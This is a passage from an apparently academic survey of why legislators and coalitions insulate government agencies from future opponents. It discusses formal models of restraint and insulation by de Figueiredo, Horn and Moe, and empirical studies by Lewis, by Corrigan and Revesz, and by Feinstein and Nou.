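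Lawmakers could pass a new law to correct an agency that strays from the original deal, but this rarely restores it. A simplified version of the article's argument uses a scale of pollution limits, where 0 means no limit and higher numbers are stricter. The House wants 3, the Senate 5 and the president 9. There is no limit at first, and they agree on 5. If the agency then enforces 7, the president will veto any law that loosens the limit, because he prefers 7 to 5. No new law can pass while the agency stays between 3 and 9, since any change would be worse for at least one of the three. If the agency enforces 11, all three want a looser limit, but the president will reject anything below 7, which is as far from his ideal as 11 is. The new law will fall between 7 and 9, so the House and Senate cannot get back to 5.

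The bargainers therefore try to prevent departures from their deal. They can write what they want into the statute if they know exactly what that is. If the subject is too technical or changes too fast for that, they can use procedures to give their supporters influence over the agency, such as rules about who bears the burden of proof. American law required drug companies to prove a product safe before selling it, but it required the government to prove that chemicals were dangerous, which helped the chemical companies. Advance notice of an agency's plans also lets politicians object before a decision creates supporters of its own.

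McCubbins and colleagues predict that an agency's procedures will reproduce the balance of interests behind the law and favour the groups its sponsors wanted to help. They also expect policy to change as those groups' wishes change, without new legislation. Moe objected that this account leaves out the concessions that defeated opponents obtain.

Horn's theory and theirs both treat an agency's design as protection for a bargain, but they can lead to different predictions. If one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, agrees on policy and expects to lose the next election, Horn would expect strong protection against successors. Under the other theory, the bargainers have little reason to protect themselves from one another, although they still need to control officials. MacDonald and McGrath's findings on deadlines fit Horn's theory better, because Congress set deadlines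 more often when the bargainers belonged to the same party. Other devices, such as court review, may follow a different pattern.

The theories also differ over how to help scattered beneficiaries when the subject is technical. Horn's reasoning favours settling as much as possible in the statute. McCubbins and colleagues suggest that lawmakers can instead give the agency money for its own research and for helping poorly organised groups take part in its decisions. They also describe riders, clauses in spending laws that forbid an agency to spend money on a particular action, as an easy way to keep it to the bargain. Supporters who fear the next Congress should dislike riders, because a hostile majority can use them to stop enforcement.

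Steven Balla's study of doctors' fees, *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, counts against the prediction that procedures favour a law's intended beneficiaries. Balla acknowledges that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways.

McCubbins and colleagues' main case is air pollution. In 1970 Congress let the EPA make rules through fairly informal procedures. Courts then interpreted the law as requiring the agency to prevent significant deterioration of clean air, a reading the law's sponsors had arguably not foreseen. Congress and the president could not restore the 1970 policy. In 1977 Congress required the agency to keep fuller records and explain its intentions more clearly, which McCubbins and colleagues interpret as protection against further surprises.

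Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, question whether a coalition always has one intention for courts or agencies to follow. Responding to later work by the same three scholars, they imagine two factions that cannot agree on clean air. One wants full protection everywhere, and the other would allow some pollution in pristine areas. The factions may knowingly put both positions into the law and let a court choose, much as someone might prefer an even chance of $100 to a certain $50. This is a problem for Horn too, because when a law contains a deliberate gamble, there is no agreed policy for insulation to preserve.

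### When the threat is a coalition partner

Foster and Warren (2024), in *From classical to progressive liberalism*, offer a rival explanation in which politicians create agencies because they fear their own allies. They study the United States in the late nineteenth century, when liberals, mostly educated urban professionals, disliked the power of big business but feared farmers and industrial workers more. E. L. Godkin, editor of *The Nation*, called proposals to regulate railroad rates "spoliation pure and simple".

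The farmers' movement, whose members Foster and Warren call populists, generally wanted clear rules in statutes. John Reagan, a Texas congressman, proposed to regulate railroad rates without a commission and said he did not need "the assistance of any railroad expert".

In Foster and Warren's two-period model, strict regulation in the first period gives the populists more influence over Congress in the second. In an example with invented numbers, strictness runs from 0 to 100, current policy is at 43, the liberals want 60 and the populists want 95. If policy passes 50 in the first period, the populists become the stronger partner and will get 95 in the second. This example leaves out lobbying payments and the chance of reform without an alliance.

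If the liberals refuse an alliance, policy stays 17 points from their goal in both periods, for a total loss of 34. If they help pass a statute at 60, policy matches their goal in the first period but moves to 95 in the second, and they lose 35. They therefore refuse, although both groups want stricter regulation than they have now.

An agency can make the alliance possible. Suppose its professional staff favour 75 and have enough influence to keep policy there in both periods. The liberals now lose 30, so they join. The populists lose 40, compared with 35 under a statute, but without the liberals they would lose 104.

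The same numbers show why the liberals might change their minds over time. With current policy at 48, they would lose only 24 by staying out, so no alliance would form. With policy at 40, they would lose 40 by staying out and would accept even a statute. Foster and Warren argue that events in the 1890s moved the country away from the first situation and towards one in which an agency could unite the two groups. A wave of mergers created giant corporations, the army crushed the Pullman railway strike, and Southern states took the vote from many working-class citizens, Black and white. As a result, business grew stronger and the populists became a less frightening partner.

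Horn's theory fits the farmers' side fairly well, because they were numerous and wanted the law to settle matters in advance. It explains the commission less well, because the commission gave officials the discretion that farmers distrusted. Horn could answer that railroad rates were too complicated to write into a statute. Foster and Warren argue instead that the farmers accepted the commission to win liberal support. They also disagree with Moe and de Figueiredo's claim that protecting a policy makes agencies inefficient, since in Foster and Warren's model both partners do better with the agency than without an alliance.

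The timing is not a perfect match, because Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, before the events that Foster and Warren emphasise. They note, however, that Democratic leaders were already using commissions to attract liberal voters in the 1880s. The liberals also assumed that educated officials would agree with them, which was easier to believe in 1900, when only about 2 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 24 were in college. The model also assumes that officials have enough influence to stop a later Congress from abolishing their agency, so it cannot explain why the agency survives.

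## When is insulation worth its cost?

A coalition that fears defeat can protect its programmes by insulating them, or by leaving its opponents' programmes alone while it governs, in the hope that they will later do the same. De Figueiredo (2002) modelled both options and found that evenly matched rivals can often rely on restraint, and that groups that seldom win have the most reason to insulate.

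His model consists of a "reciprocity game", in which nobody can insulate, and an "insulation game", in which each group has one chance to do so.

### Restraint between rivals

Two groups, A and B, compete for office over an endless series of terms. A wins each term with probability γ, and B with probability 1 − γ. The winner puts its own programme in place and decides whether to overturn the other side's. A programme that stands alone is worth 1 per term to its owner and nothing to the rival. If both programmes stand, each group gets β, a number between 0 and 1. A benefit one term away is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now, so patient groups have a δ close to 1.

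Suppose A represents unions and wants a factory inspectorate, while B represents business and wants an export credit office. The two agencies can coexist, but they compete for money and staff. If β is 0.6, each agency delivers 60 per cent of what it would deliver alone, and the combined benefit is 1.2.

A now takes office and finds B's credit office running. If A closes it, A gets 1 this term. B will then close the inspectorate whenever it governs, and A will do the same to the credit office, so in later terms A gets 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. That makes overturning worth 1 + δγ/(1 − δ) in total. If both sides show restraint, A gets β every term, or β/(1 − δ) in total. Restraint is at least as good for A when

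β ≥ 1 − δ(1 − γ).

The condition for B is the same with the odds swapped, β ≥ 1 − δγ. Both must hold, so mutual restraint requires

β ≥ 1 − δ × min(γ, 1 − γ),

where the last term is the weaker group's chance of winning. With δ at 0.9, the threshold is 0.55 in an even race and 0.82 when A wins four elections in five. The stronger group causes the difference. In the lopsided race B would accept a β as low as 0.28, but A has little reason to share when B will so rarely be in a position to retaliate.

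Moe argued that the danger of losing power leads groups to design agencies defensively and wastefully. In the reciprocity game, the same danger encourages good behaviour, provided both sides face it.

Restraint must also produce a surplus. The threshold never falls below one half, so two groups that only divide a fixed benefit will fight over it. De Figueiredo suggests several sources of surplus. Groups may dislike risk and prefer a steady, moderate benefit to alternating large gains and losses, or programmes may work better when they are not repeatedly dismantled. The groups may also care about different things, as when each legislator values a project at home more than he minds paying for projects elsewhere.

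Risk aversion can lead groups to compromise even when they want opposite things. Suppose A's ideal policy is 0 on a scale, B's is 100, and each group's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. With δ at 0.9 and an even race, both would accept any lasting policy between about 33 and 67. If A wins four times in five, the acceptable range narrows to between about 15 and 42, which favours A.

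The calculations assume that one breach ends restraint for good, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. De Figueiredo uses it as a test case because restraint that fails under such a harsh punishment will also fail under milder ones. Shorter punishments give the same pattern but a higher threshold. If the punishment lasts only three terms, evenly matched groups need a β of about 0.65.

Restraint depends on both sides governing often, not on elections being unpredictable, so "political uncertainty" is a slightly misleading name for the condition. If A and B took turns in office, the threshold would be 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.53, slightly below the 0.55 for a random but even race. It would be lower because a group that overturned its rival's programme would be certain to face retaliation in the next term. In a random race, the group might win again and postpone the retaliation.

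Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011) reached a similar result in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, which models an economy whose ruling party changes. The best outcomes, in which politics does not distort people's decisions about work, are easier to sustain when the same party is less likely to stay in power. However, their 2009 version adds that distortions still decline when one group rules for a long time. A country may therefore have good policy under a dominant party even though its political system makes compromise harder.

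De Figueiredo thinks the reciprocity game fits parliamentary systems in which one majority can repeal any protection its predecessors wrote into law. Policy in these systems should be most stable when the main parties alternate in office fairly evenly. The Conservatives' acceptance of the Bank of England's independence is consistent with this prediction, although fear of how investors would react could explain it equally well.

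### Adding the option to insulate

In the insulation game, a group that wins office for the first time can make its programme permanent by insulating it from opponents. The rigid rules and slow procedures that come with insulation multiply the programme's value by α, a number below 1. If α is 0.7, the programme loses 30 per cent of its value.

Suppose B has not insulated and both sides overturn whatever they can. If A insulates, it gets α in the terms when it governs, because it removes B's programme, and αβ in the terms when B governs, because both programmes then stand. Counting from A's first term in office, the total is

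α × [1 + δ(γ + (1 − γ)β)/(1 − δ)].

Without insulation A gets 1 + δγ/(1 − δ), exactly as in the fight over the credit office. A therefore insulates when

α ≥ (1 − δ + δγ) / (1 − δ + δγ + δ(1 − γ)β).

The condition is the same if payoffs are counted from before the first election, as in De Figueiredo's appendix, because A gets nothing until it first governs, whatever it plans to do.

With δ at 0.9 and β at 0.6, a group that wins one election in five will insulate if α is at least 0.39, which means it will give up to about three fifths of its programme's value for permanence. A group that wins four in five will insulate only if α is at least 0.88, so it will give up little more than a tenth.

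The gap is so wide because insulation burdens a group only in the terms when it governs. In opposition, the group is better off with even a clumsy programme than with none. A dominant group that governs in four terms out of five therefore bears the burden in four terms for protection it needs in one, while a weak group that governs in only one term bears it in that term and benefits in the other four. The simple insurance calculation left out this second advantage of weakness because it treated the premium as fixed.

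A group's decision also depends on its rival's. If B has insulated its agency, that agency remains even when A holds office, so office is worth less to A and a permanent agency of its own is worth relatively more. By the appendix's formula, the thresholds then fall to 0.30 for the group that wins one election in five and 0.85 for the group that wins four in five.

The two sets of thresholds together determine who insulates at each level of α. The ranges below are again for δ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, assuming that both sides overturn what they can.

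| Chances of winning | Neither group insulates | Only the weaker group insulates | Both groups insulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | α below 0.67 | Never | α above 0.58 |
| 60–40 | α below 0.59 | α from 0.59 to 0.67 | α above 0.67 |
| 70–30 | α below 0.49 | α from 0.49 to 0.76 | α above 0.76 |
| 80–20 | α below 0.39 | α from 0.39 to 0.85 | α above 0.85 |

De Figueiredo states his results as four propositions, the third in three parts. In words, they are:

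1. Rivals can sustain restraint if coexistence is valuable enough to both.
2. The more even the race, the less valuable coexistence has to be.
3. If insulation is cheap, both groups insulate. If its cost is moderate, only one does. If it is very expensive, neither does, and they either show restraint or overturn each other's programmes, as in the reciprocity game.
4. As the race becomes more even, there are more cases in which both groups insulate and more in which neither does, but fewer in which only one does.

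The last proposition is the main reply to Moe. Greater uncertainty makes the two sides behave alike, and the cost of insulation determines whether both insulate or both refrain. Greater uncertainty therefore does not always lead to more insulation.

In the even race, the ranges overlap when α is between 0.58 and 0.67, so each group insulates if it expects the other to and refrains otherwise. De Figueiredo concedes in a note that his equilibria are not unique, but this matters more than he allows, because it undermines his conclusion that groups will never cooperate unless insulation is prohibitively expensive. In an even race with α at 0.7 and B's programme already in place, restraint is worth a total of 6 to A (0.6 divided by 0.1), while insulating and then overturning B's programme is worth 5.74. A would do better to keep cooperating as long as it trusted B to do the same.

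Without that trust, both groups insulate and end up with αβ, or 0.42 per term. They would have averaged 0.5 by continuing to overturn each other's programmes, and 0.6 by showing restraint. So insulation can leave both sides worse off than the conflict it was meant to protect them from, even though each is right to insulate once the other has.

### Why the weak build the clumsier agencies

A group's willingness to insulate its agencies falls steadily as its electoral strength grows, and of all these results, this one has the clearest consequences for agency design. Dominant groups govern most of the time, which gives their policies continuity and lets them keep their agencies flexible. Weak groups rely on procedures and rigid mandates for continuity. Both groups' policies may last, but the weak group's deliver less.

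De Figueiredo points out that a group's expectation of rarely governing can be self-confirming. The group uses its one opportunity to create an insulated agency that works badly, and voters may take the agency's performance as a sign that the group does not deserve power. A critic would see incompetence, although the founders had sensibly accepted worse performance in exchange for protecting the agency from their successors.

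De Figueiredo also accuses Moe of choosing favourable examples. The environmentalists behind the EPA and the consumer groups behind the product safety commission had long been shut out of power, so they had good reason to accept heavy burdens on their agencies in exchange for permanence. Moe did not ask whether business, the usual winner, would have burdened its own agencies similarly. De Figueiredo expects it would not. If groups create agencies at a steady rate while they govern, the usual winners create most of them, so most agencies should have little insulation. In that case, fear of losing power could not explain why bureaucracy in general is inefficient.

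That conclusion depends on α, which nobody has measured and which surely differs from one device to another. A fixed term for an agency's head may reduce the agency's value to its creators only slightly, while a statute that dictates every procedure may reduce it a lot. If α is 0.95 for the fixed term, even a group that wins four elections in five would want it. The model is therefore consistent with dominant groups using mild forms of insulation everywhere, but it rules out their using forms that sacrifice much of the agency's value. This prediction is narrower but probably more useful for comparing real agencies.

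### Radio and the tariff

De Figueiredo gives two historical examples. The first is American radio, which grew from no broadcasting stations at the start of 1919 to 564 by 1922, while the law lagged behind. Courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that the Secretary of Commerce could neither refuse licences nor make rules, and stations drowned out one another's signals. Listeners and religious groups wanted regulation, and so did broadcasters, who hoped to end the interference and protect their position against newcomers. The broadcasters soon had a strong trade association, while consumers remained largely unorganised, so the industry had little reason to fear that a hostile group would later control the regulator.

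The Radio Act of 1927 gave the new Federal Radio Commission wide discretion, limited mainly by an instruction to serve the public interest. According to de Figueiredo, Congress considered having the whole commission decide licence appeals but instead gave each commissioner authority over one of five regional zones. This made decisions faster and left the agency more exposed to a single hostile appointment. When Congress replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934, some broadcasters who had lost their licences asked for fuller court review, but Congress kept that review narrow.

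This fits the prediction that secure groups leave their agencies flexible. But radio was also a new technology that legislators did not understand well, and a need for expertise would have led them to write an equally loose statute. The case is also a weak test of the model because the broadcasters were safe for a different reason. Almost everyone agreed with them, while the model's dominant group is safe because it beats an opponent who wants something else. Congress also provided some insulation by giving the FCC's members fixed terms and capping the number from any one party.

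The tariff is a better match, because the two parties wanted opposite things and one of them usually won. Republicans favoured high tariffs to protect American industry, and Democrats favoured low ones. Of the thirty Congresses between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both chambers in eighteen and Democrats in five, with control divided in the other seven. Excluding the divided Congresses, the Democrats' share is 22 per cent, and restraint would have required a β of about 0.80 with δ at 0.9.

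The parties did not show restraint on tariffs. Republicans raised them in 1890, Democrats cut them in 1894, and Republicans raised them again in 1897. Democrats cut them again in 1913, and Republicans reversed that cut in 1922 and raised tariffs further in 1930. The one exception is the Republican tariff of 1909, which de Figueiredo's table lists as a decrease.

In 1934 the Democrats changed their method and passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which let the president negotiate tariff reductions with other countries. De Figueiredo follows Michael Bailey, Judith Goldstein and Barry Weingast, who argue that presidents of either party favour freer trade than their colleagues in Congress do, because presidents must please a national electorate. The Democrats could therefore expect lower tariffs even after Republicans regained Congress. The Republicans, who could count on returning to power,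 had never tried to protect their own tariffs this way.

The Act shows that how a coalition insulates a policy depends on whom it fears. Moe's environmentalists wanted to keep their agency away from presidents, while the Democrats of 1934 protected their policy by giving the president authority over it. The protection was also weaker than in the model, because the president's negotiating authority expired every three years unless Congress renewed it.

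De Figueiredo adds that changes of the party in power would not have moved tariffs so much if the two sides had been evenly matched. A single history cannot confirm that, and he presents both cases as illustrations. The systematic tests compare many agencies whose creators had different political prospects.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Part of the disagreement with Moe is about what "uncertainty" means. De Figueiredo defines it by how close γ is to one half, so a group with a 5 per cent chance of winning faces very little uncertainty. Moe would say that this group has the most to fear, because it is nearly certain to lose. De Figueiredo accepts in a note that his results support Moe's intuition if uncertainty means a group's own chance of losing. Under either definition, he adds that some groups have more to fear than others, and that two groups who share the fear may prefer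 restraint.

Permanent protection is the model's least realistic assumption, as the Supreme Court's decision on the FTC showed. De Figueiredo says that protection for a limited number of terms gives similar results, and a small extension of the model supports him. Suppose an insulated programme has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each term its opponents are in power, and its creators cannot restore the protection once it is broken. With δ at 0.9 and β at 0.6, the group that wins one election in five now needs an α of 0.55 instead of 0.39. If the chance of survival is only 50 per cent, it needs 0.75. The group that wins four in five needs 0.91 when the chance is 80 per cent and 0.94 when it is 50 per cent. Weak groups are still more willing than strong ones to insulate, but they will accept a smaller sacrifice than they would for permanent protection.

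Opponents can also ruin a programme without removing it. *Administrative Sabotage*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes how presidents and their appointees have undermined programmes they were supposed to run, through their choice of agency heads, budgets, regulations and positions in court. In the model, an insulated programme is worth αβ to its creators under a hostile government. If that government can appoint an agency head who does not want the programme to work, the true value may be close to zero, and the creators will have gained very little in return for what they gave up to insulate it.

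A programme can also lose value without any hostile intent. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin 2024) uses the term "policy decay" for the way a policy fits the world less well as technology, society and the economy change. Insulation makes this worse if it prevents updates. Suppose an insulated programme loses 5 per cent of its value each term and even its creators cannot repair it, while an uninsulated group starts afresh whenever it returns to office. The weak group's threshold then rises from 0.39 to 0.56. The strong group would not insulate at any α, because an obsolete programme would burden it through all its future terms in government. However, a coalition that leaves its policy open to revision cannot assume that it will like the revisions. Callander and Martin argue that the need to repair a decaying policy gives the majority party leverage and the minority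 a reason to obstruct.

In the model each group also has only one chance to insulate, when it first wins. This assumption is meant to reflect how rarely a group can pass major legislation, but it prevents a government from waiting until defeat is near. If the group that usually wins four elections in five knew it would lose the next one, and could add the protection just before leaving office, its threshold would fall from 0.88 to 0.81. A dominant party might therefore begin to insulate late in its rule, even if it saw no need to at the start.

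De Figueiredo also assumes that groups know their odds of holding power and that these odds never change. He attributes the Democrats' 1934 trade law to their position as the weaker party over the previous sixty years, but they then held both chambers of Congress until 1947. The explanation still works if the Democrats judged their future by their past. A historian would have to establish what they expected, because neither the earlier record nor the later results can show it.

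Finally, restraint requires both groups to last long enough to punish and be punished. Many enacting coalitions break up after a single bill. A group that cares only half as much about the next term as about this one (δ = 0.5) would need a β of 0.75 even if both sides were equally likely to win. A president who expects to be gone in four years may care even less about retaliation against his party's programmes after he leaves. Strong parties and permanent interest groups fit the model better, so restraint should be more common where they dominate politics.

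Changing the payoff structure matters less. When the groups split a fixed benefit, de Figueiredo still finds that insulation is worthwhile if its cost is low enough. But the two sides' shares may be unequal, so the balance point need not be at even odds. Near that point, a more even race can have the opposite effect.

### What several veto points change

De Figueiredo extends the reciprocity game, in which one election decides who controls policy, to a system where a group must control several institutions at once to change policy. The group has the same chance of winning each institution, independent of whether it wins the others. If control is divided, the existing policy stays.

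Restraint is harder to sustain when there are three institutions. With δ at 0.9 and an even race, the required β rises from 0.55 to about 0.65. If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning each institution, it rises from 0.82 to about 0.99, which practically rules restraint out. Once A has overturned B's programme, B can retaliate only by winning all three institutions in the same term, and its chance of that is less than 1 per cent. Veto points protect whoever moved last, usually the stronger side. The effect is weaker when election results are linked across institutions, but de Figueiredo shows that an even race is still the most favourable to restraint.

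Invernizzi and Ting (2024), in *Institutions and political restraint*, reached a compatible conclusion using a model in which informal norms and formal checks both limit what a majority can do. They found that cooperation can be easier with fewer checks and balances if the norms are strict enough, and that norms are harder to sustain when the minority party upholds them. A country that relies on legal barriers may therefore lose some of the mutual restraint that would have made those barriers less necessary.

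Veto points also affect the case for insulation, because they protect ordinary statutes. If opponents must control three independent institutions to repeal a programme, and have an even chance of winning each, an uninsulated programme would last eight terms on average. Against a rival with an 80 per cent chance in each institution, it would last about two. Extra protection against repeal is therefore worth most to the weak group, which can also expect to control all three institutions only once in 125 terms and so has little prospect of rebuilding what it loses. An evenly matched group, whose programme is already harder to repeal, has more to gain from devices that limit what a hostile president can do without a new law, such as removal protection or funding outside the annual budget.

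## Do politicians who expect to lose power build more insulated agencies?

The best-known statistical study of why American politicians insulate agencies is David Lewis's 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*. It covers agencies that Congress and the executive branch created between 1946 and 1997. Lewis recorded each agency's location in the government and whether it had any of four protective features, such as a multi-member board or fixed terms. He then looked for the political conditions that made these features more common.

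Lewis expected Congress to insulate agencies from current or future presidents whose aims differ from its own. In a reply to his critics, *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, he stresses that Congress can do this only if enough members agree on a design. He used divided government, in which the president's party does not control both chambers, as a measure of differing aims. He used the president's approval rating as a sign of how long the president would stay in office, and the size of the House majority as a sign of whether Congress could agree.

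He found that divided government made insulation more likely, but only when the majority was large, usually between 57 and 63 per cent of the House. Insulation was less likely under unified government, and became even less likely as the president's party held more seats in Congress.

This is only an indirect test of political insurance. Under divided government the opponent already holds the White House, so a congressional majority may insulate an agency without considering the next election. Of the three measures, only the approval rating relates to who will hold power in the future, and its effect is ambiguous. A popular president may stay in office longer, which gives a hostile Congress more reason to insulate an agency, but he is also better able to refuse it.

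### The dispute over divided government

Legal scholars came to cite Lewis for the claim that divided government produces independent agencies. Corrigan and Revesz argued in *The Genesis of Independent Agencies* (2017) that his own estimates implied the opposite under almost all plausible conditions.

One set of estimates can support both readings, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose divided government changes the chance that an agency is insulated by 3 × (*m* − 58) percentage points, where *m* is the majority's percentage of House seats. Divided government then raises the chance by 12 points when the majority holds 62 per cent of seats and lowers it by 12 points when the majority holds 54 per cent. Whether divided government "increases insulation" depends on how often the House majority exceeds 58 per cent.

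Corrigan and Revesz concluded that for four of Lewis's five measures of insulation, no reasonable majority was large enough for divided government to have a positive estimated effect. Lewis replied that they had misread the estimates and that about 20 per cent of the observed cases had a large enough majority. Even if he is right, divided government had no positive estimated effect in the other 80 per cent. When he added margins of error, which his book had left out, he could not rule out an effect of zero for four of the five measures.

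The two sides also disagree about which agencies to count.

| | Lewis | Corrigan and Revesz |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1946–1997 | 1887–2015 |
| Agencies | New agencies of many kinds, including bureaus inside departments and agencies that no longer exist | 68 agencies that Congress created by statute and that still existed in 2015, with few bureaus |
| Strength of Congress | Size of the House majority | Size of the majority in each chamber, and whether it belongs to the president's party |
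| Main result | Divided government raises the chance of insulation if the majority is large | A larger Senate majority raises the chance if it opposes the president |

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies* (2017), an essay for The Regulatory Review, Corrigan and Revesz describe their study, which was limited to agencies with the powers that matter most in administrative law: making rules, deciding cases and enforcing the law. Congress was less likely to protect an agency's heads from removal when the president was popular. Control of the Senate also made a difference, but control of the House had no similar effect. They suggest this may be because the Senate confirms appointments, or because a minority of senators can block a bill by refusing to let debate end (a filibuster).

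Lewis's main objection is that their sample leaves out most uninsulated agencies. Of its 68 agencies, 53 have some form of insulation. When Congress wants an agency that the president can control, it often assigns the task to the executive branch and lets the president or a department head set up the office. Howell and Lewis (*Agencies by Presidential Design*, 2002) examined 425 agencies from 1946 to 1995 and found that those set up by executive action were significantly less insulated than those set up by law. The 68 also exclude agencies that Congress abolished before 2015, which Lewis argues were disproportionately uninsulated. A sample with few uninsulated agencies has little variation to explain, so estimates of the effect of politics will tend to be too small.

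He also found odd founding dates in their data, which lists the Department of Labor under 1977 and the Social Security Administration under 1995. A wrong date can match an agency with the wrong president and Congress.

Lewis concedes some of Corrigan and Revesz's criticisms. He had treated fixed terms as removal protection, and he had not allowed for the president's party holding one chamber of Congress but not the other. The second flaw mattered little, because during divided government between 1946 and 1997 the president's party never held the House and held the Senate only from 1981 to 1986. When he dropped those six years and used the Senate majority instead, the effect appeared at about 60 per cent. He notes that this is the share needed to end a filibuster, but that can explain the result for less than half of his period, because the Senate required two-thirds until 1975.

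The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both find more insulation when a large Senate majority opposes the president, and neither finds that divided government is enough by itself. They still disagree about which agencies make a fair sample and how much politics explains. Corrigan and Revesz stress that their variables account for little of the variation between agencies. Lewis replies that, by their own figures, a rise in a hostile Senate majority from 50 to 60 per cent adds 25 to 36 percentage points to the chance of an insulating feature. The baseline is about 33 per cent, so this roughly doubles the chance. Both can be right, because a factor can have a large effect and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

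Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices consumer lending, in July 2010, when Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency. They gave it funding outside the annual budget and protected its director from removal. The bureau is a counterexample to the divided-government hypothesis but a promising case for the insurance theory, since the Democrats lost the House four months later.

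B. Dan Wood and John Bohte came closer to testing insurance in *Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design*, their study of 141 federal agencies. Besides conflict between the president and Congress, they considered conflict within the coalition, turnover in elections and the dominance of one party as reasons to expect later interference. All four had statistically significant effects on the agencies' structure, procedures and monitoring, but that does not establish that the effects were large. Turnover in past elections is also only a stand-in for what a coalition expected from the next one.

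### Weak parties in the states

De Figueiredo predicted that groups which seldom govern insulate most. American states offer a better test of this prediction because many legislatures have faced the same choice. In *Budget institutions and political insulation*, de Figueiredo (2003) asked why 43 of the 50 states gave their governors an item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a spending bill and sign the rest. Most of these provisions came from legislatures, which gave up part of their own power over the budget.

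A conservative majority that expects to keep winning gains little from an item veto, because it can hold spending down itself. A conservative majority that expects to lose may want the veto badly, because it can only remove spending. Even a governor from the other party could not use it to add spending to a later, liberal budget.

The working-paper version, *Endogenous Budget Institutions And Political Insulation* (2001), covers state legislatures from the 1860s to 1994. De Figueiredo measured a party's prospects by how many of the previous three legislatures it had controlled. He classed the Democrats as the fiscal conservatives until 1912 and the Republicans after that, because he found that Republican legislatures had spent more in the earlier period.

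When conservatives had enough seats to propose an item veto, the legislature had an estimated 6 per cent chance of adopting it if conservatives had historically been weak, 3 per cent if their record was average and 2 per cent if they had been strong. For liberals, the chance stayed between 1 and 2 per cent whatever their past strength. Conservative control alone did not predict adoption. Neither did a recent jump in spending, which counts against the simpler view that states adopt the item veto to deal with a budget crisis.

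The effect is proportionally large but statistically fragile. The key result has a *p*-value of 0.05 in the main model and 0.07 in a version that includes spending. A *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Both figures come from one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction, and the more common two-sided test would double them. There are also few adoptions to study. De Figueiredo had to leave out states that adopted the veto within six years of joining the Union and two states with nonpartisan politics, which leaves fewer than thirty.

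The history of the South gives another reason for doubt. Twenty-six of the 43 states adopted the item veto as part of a complete new constitution. In Arkansas in 1874 and Alabama in 1875, Democrats wrote those constitutions just after taking power back from the Republicans who had governed during Reconstruction. These Democrats look weak on a measure based on the previous three legislatures, but they later dominated both states for generations. They may have adopted the veto because they wanted cheap government and had their first chance to get it. However, de Figueiredo found the same pattern when he excluded full constitutional revisions and when he used later election results instead of earlier ones, so such cases probably do not explain the whole finding.

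He also tested a version of the theory in which weak parties, whether conservative or liberal, adopt the item veto if they usually hold the governorship. The data did not support this version. Only conservatives behaved as predicted, perhaps because only they benefit from a device that can cut spending but not raise it.

De Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh (2004), in *The Political Economy of State-Level Administrative Procedure Acts*, studied the general laws on how a state's agencies make rules and found the opposite partisan slant. States were more likely to adopt such an act when Democrats with a legislative supermajority faced a Republican governor, or when Democrats seemed to hold power only temporarily. According to Baugus, Bose and Jacob (2024), in *Preference alignment or executive predominance*, American regulators worked without such restrictions before 1941. Several states had passed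 an act by 1946, but it took another forty years for all of them to do so.

Insurance theory predicts the finding about temporary control. The finding about Republican governors is closer to Lewis's, because the opponent was already in office. It is harder to explain why only Democrats acted this way. They may have had more regulatory programmes to protect, and slow procedures would have hindered a Republican who wanted to dismantle them. But an act of this kind is a blunt form of insurance, because it covers every agency in the state, including ones the Democrats disliked.

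Together, the state studies support the prediction that parties with poor prospects adopt a protective device when it suits their policies. This prediction is narrower than the one de Figueiredo's model makes. It is plausible, but it is also easier to fit to the facts, because a researcher who sees which party used a device can usually think of a reason why it suited that party.

### Appointees on their way out

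An administration can also insulate decisions without a new law. Congress gives most powers to an agency's political appointees, who can pass some of them to career civil servants. Later appointees cannot easily dismiss those civil servants. Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic Subdelegation*, found 1,596 such transfers in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, between 1979 and 2019. They counted only transfers of the power to make decisions, such as granting a waiver or settling a debt, and not requests for advice.

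New appointees can take a power back, but doing so takes effort. They must first discover that a civil servant holds it. A former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, warned newcomers that they might read in a newspaper about a "Commission action" they had never heard of. More than 376 rules let staff there act with the commission's authority. An agency that has published a transfer must also publish any reversal, and courts may hold it to its own rules in the meantime. The average agency made about one transfer a year and almost no reversals.

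Feinstein and Nou estimated the politics of appointees and civil servants from their campaign donations. Agencies where the two groups were further apart made fewer transfers. A move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of political distance was associated with 1.46 fewer transfers a year. Their simpler linear models give a smaller effect, of 0.5 to 0.8 fewer for each unit of distance (one standard deviation among all donors).

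That result fits the insurance explanation, but it would also follow if appointees wanted to save time and trusted people who agreed with them. The timing of transfers is better evidence. Feinstein and Nou compared the last three months of a presidency, before the other party took over, with other months. Transfers were more frequent in those last months in every model. In the models designed for counts of rare events, the estimated rate was roughly three to fifteen times its normal level, so the size of the effect is close to unknown. The increase was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in ten of the 24 models in their tables, and in none of the eight linear ones.

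Appointees transferred more of their powers when they knew that opponents were about to take office. The end of a four-year term does not by itself explain this increase, because transfers fell when a president had just won re-election and appointees expected four more years.

Appointees transferred more powers each year under the first Trump administration than in any year under Obama, which is harder to explain as entrenchment because Trump's advisers were openly hostile to the civil service. Feinstein and Nou present entrenchment as only part of the explanation and accept that appointees may also transfer powers for reasons of expertise and efficiency. Their data leave out transfers that agencies recorded in internal manuals or made by word of mouth.

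### Courts as insurance

Scholars have asked a similar question about courts. In *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975), William Landes and Richard Posner anticipated Horn's argument about the value of durable laws. They argued that independent judges are more likely to enforce the original bargain behind a statute, whereas judges who answered to the current majority would reinterpret it to please that majority. This explains why legislators might want independent courts, but not why only some countries have them.

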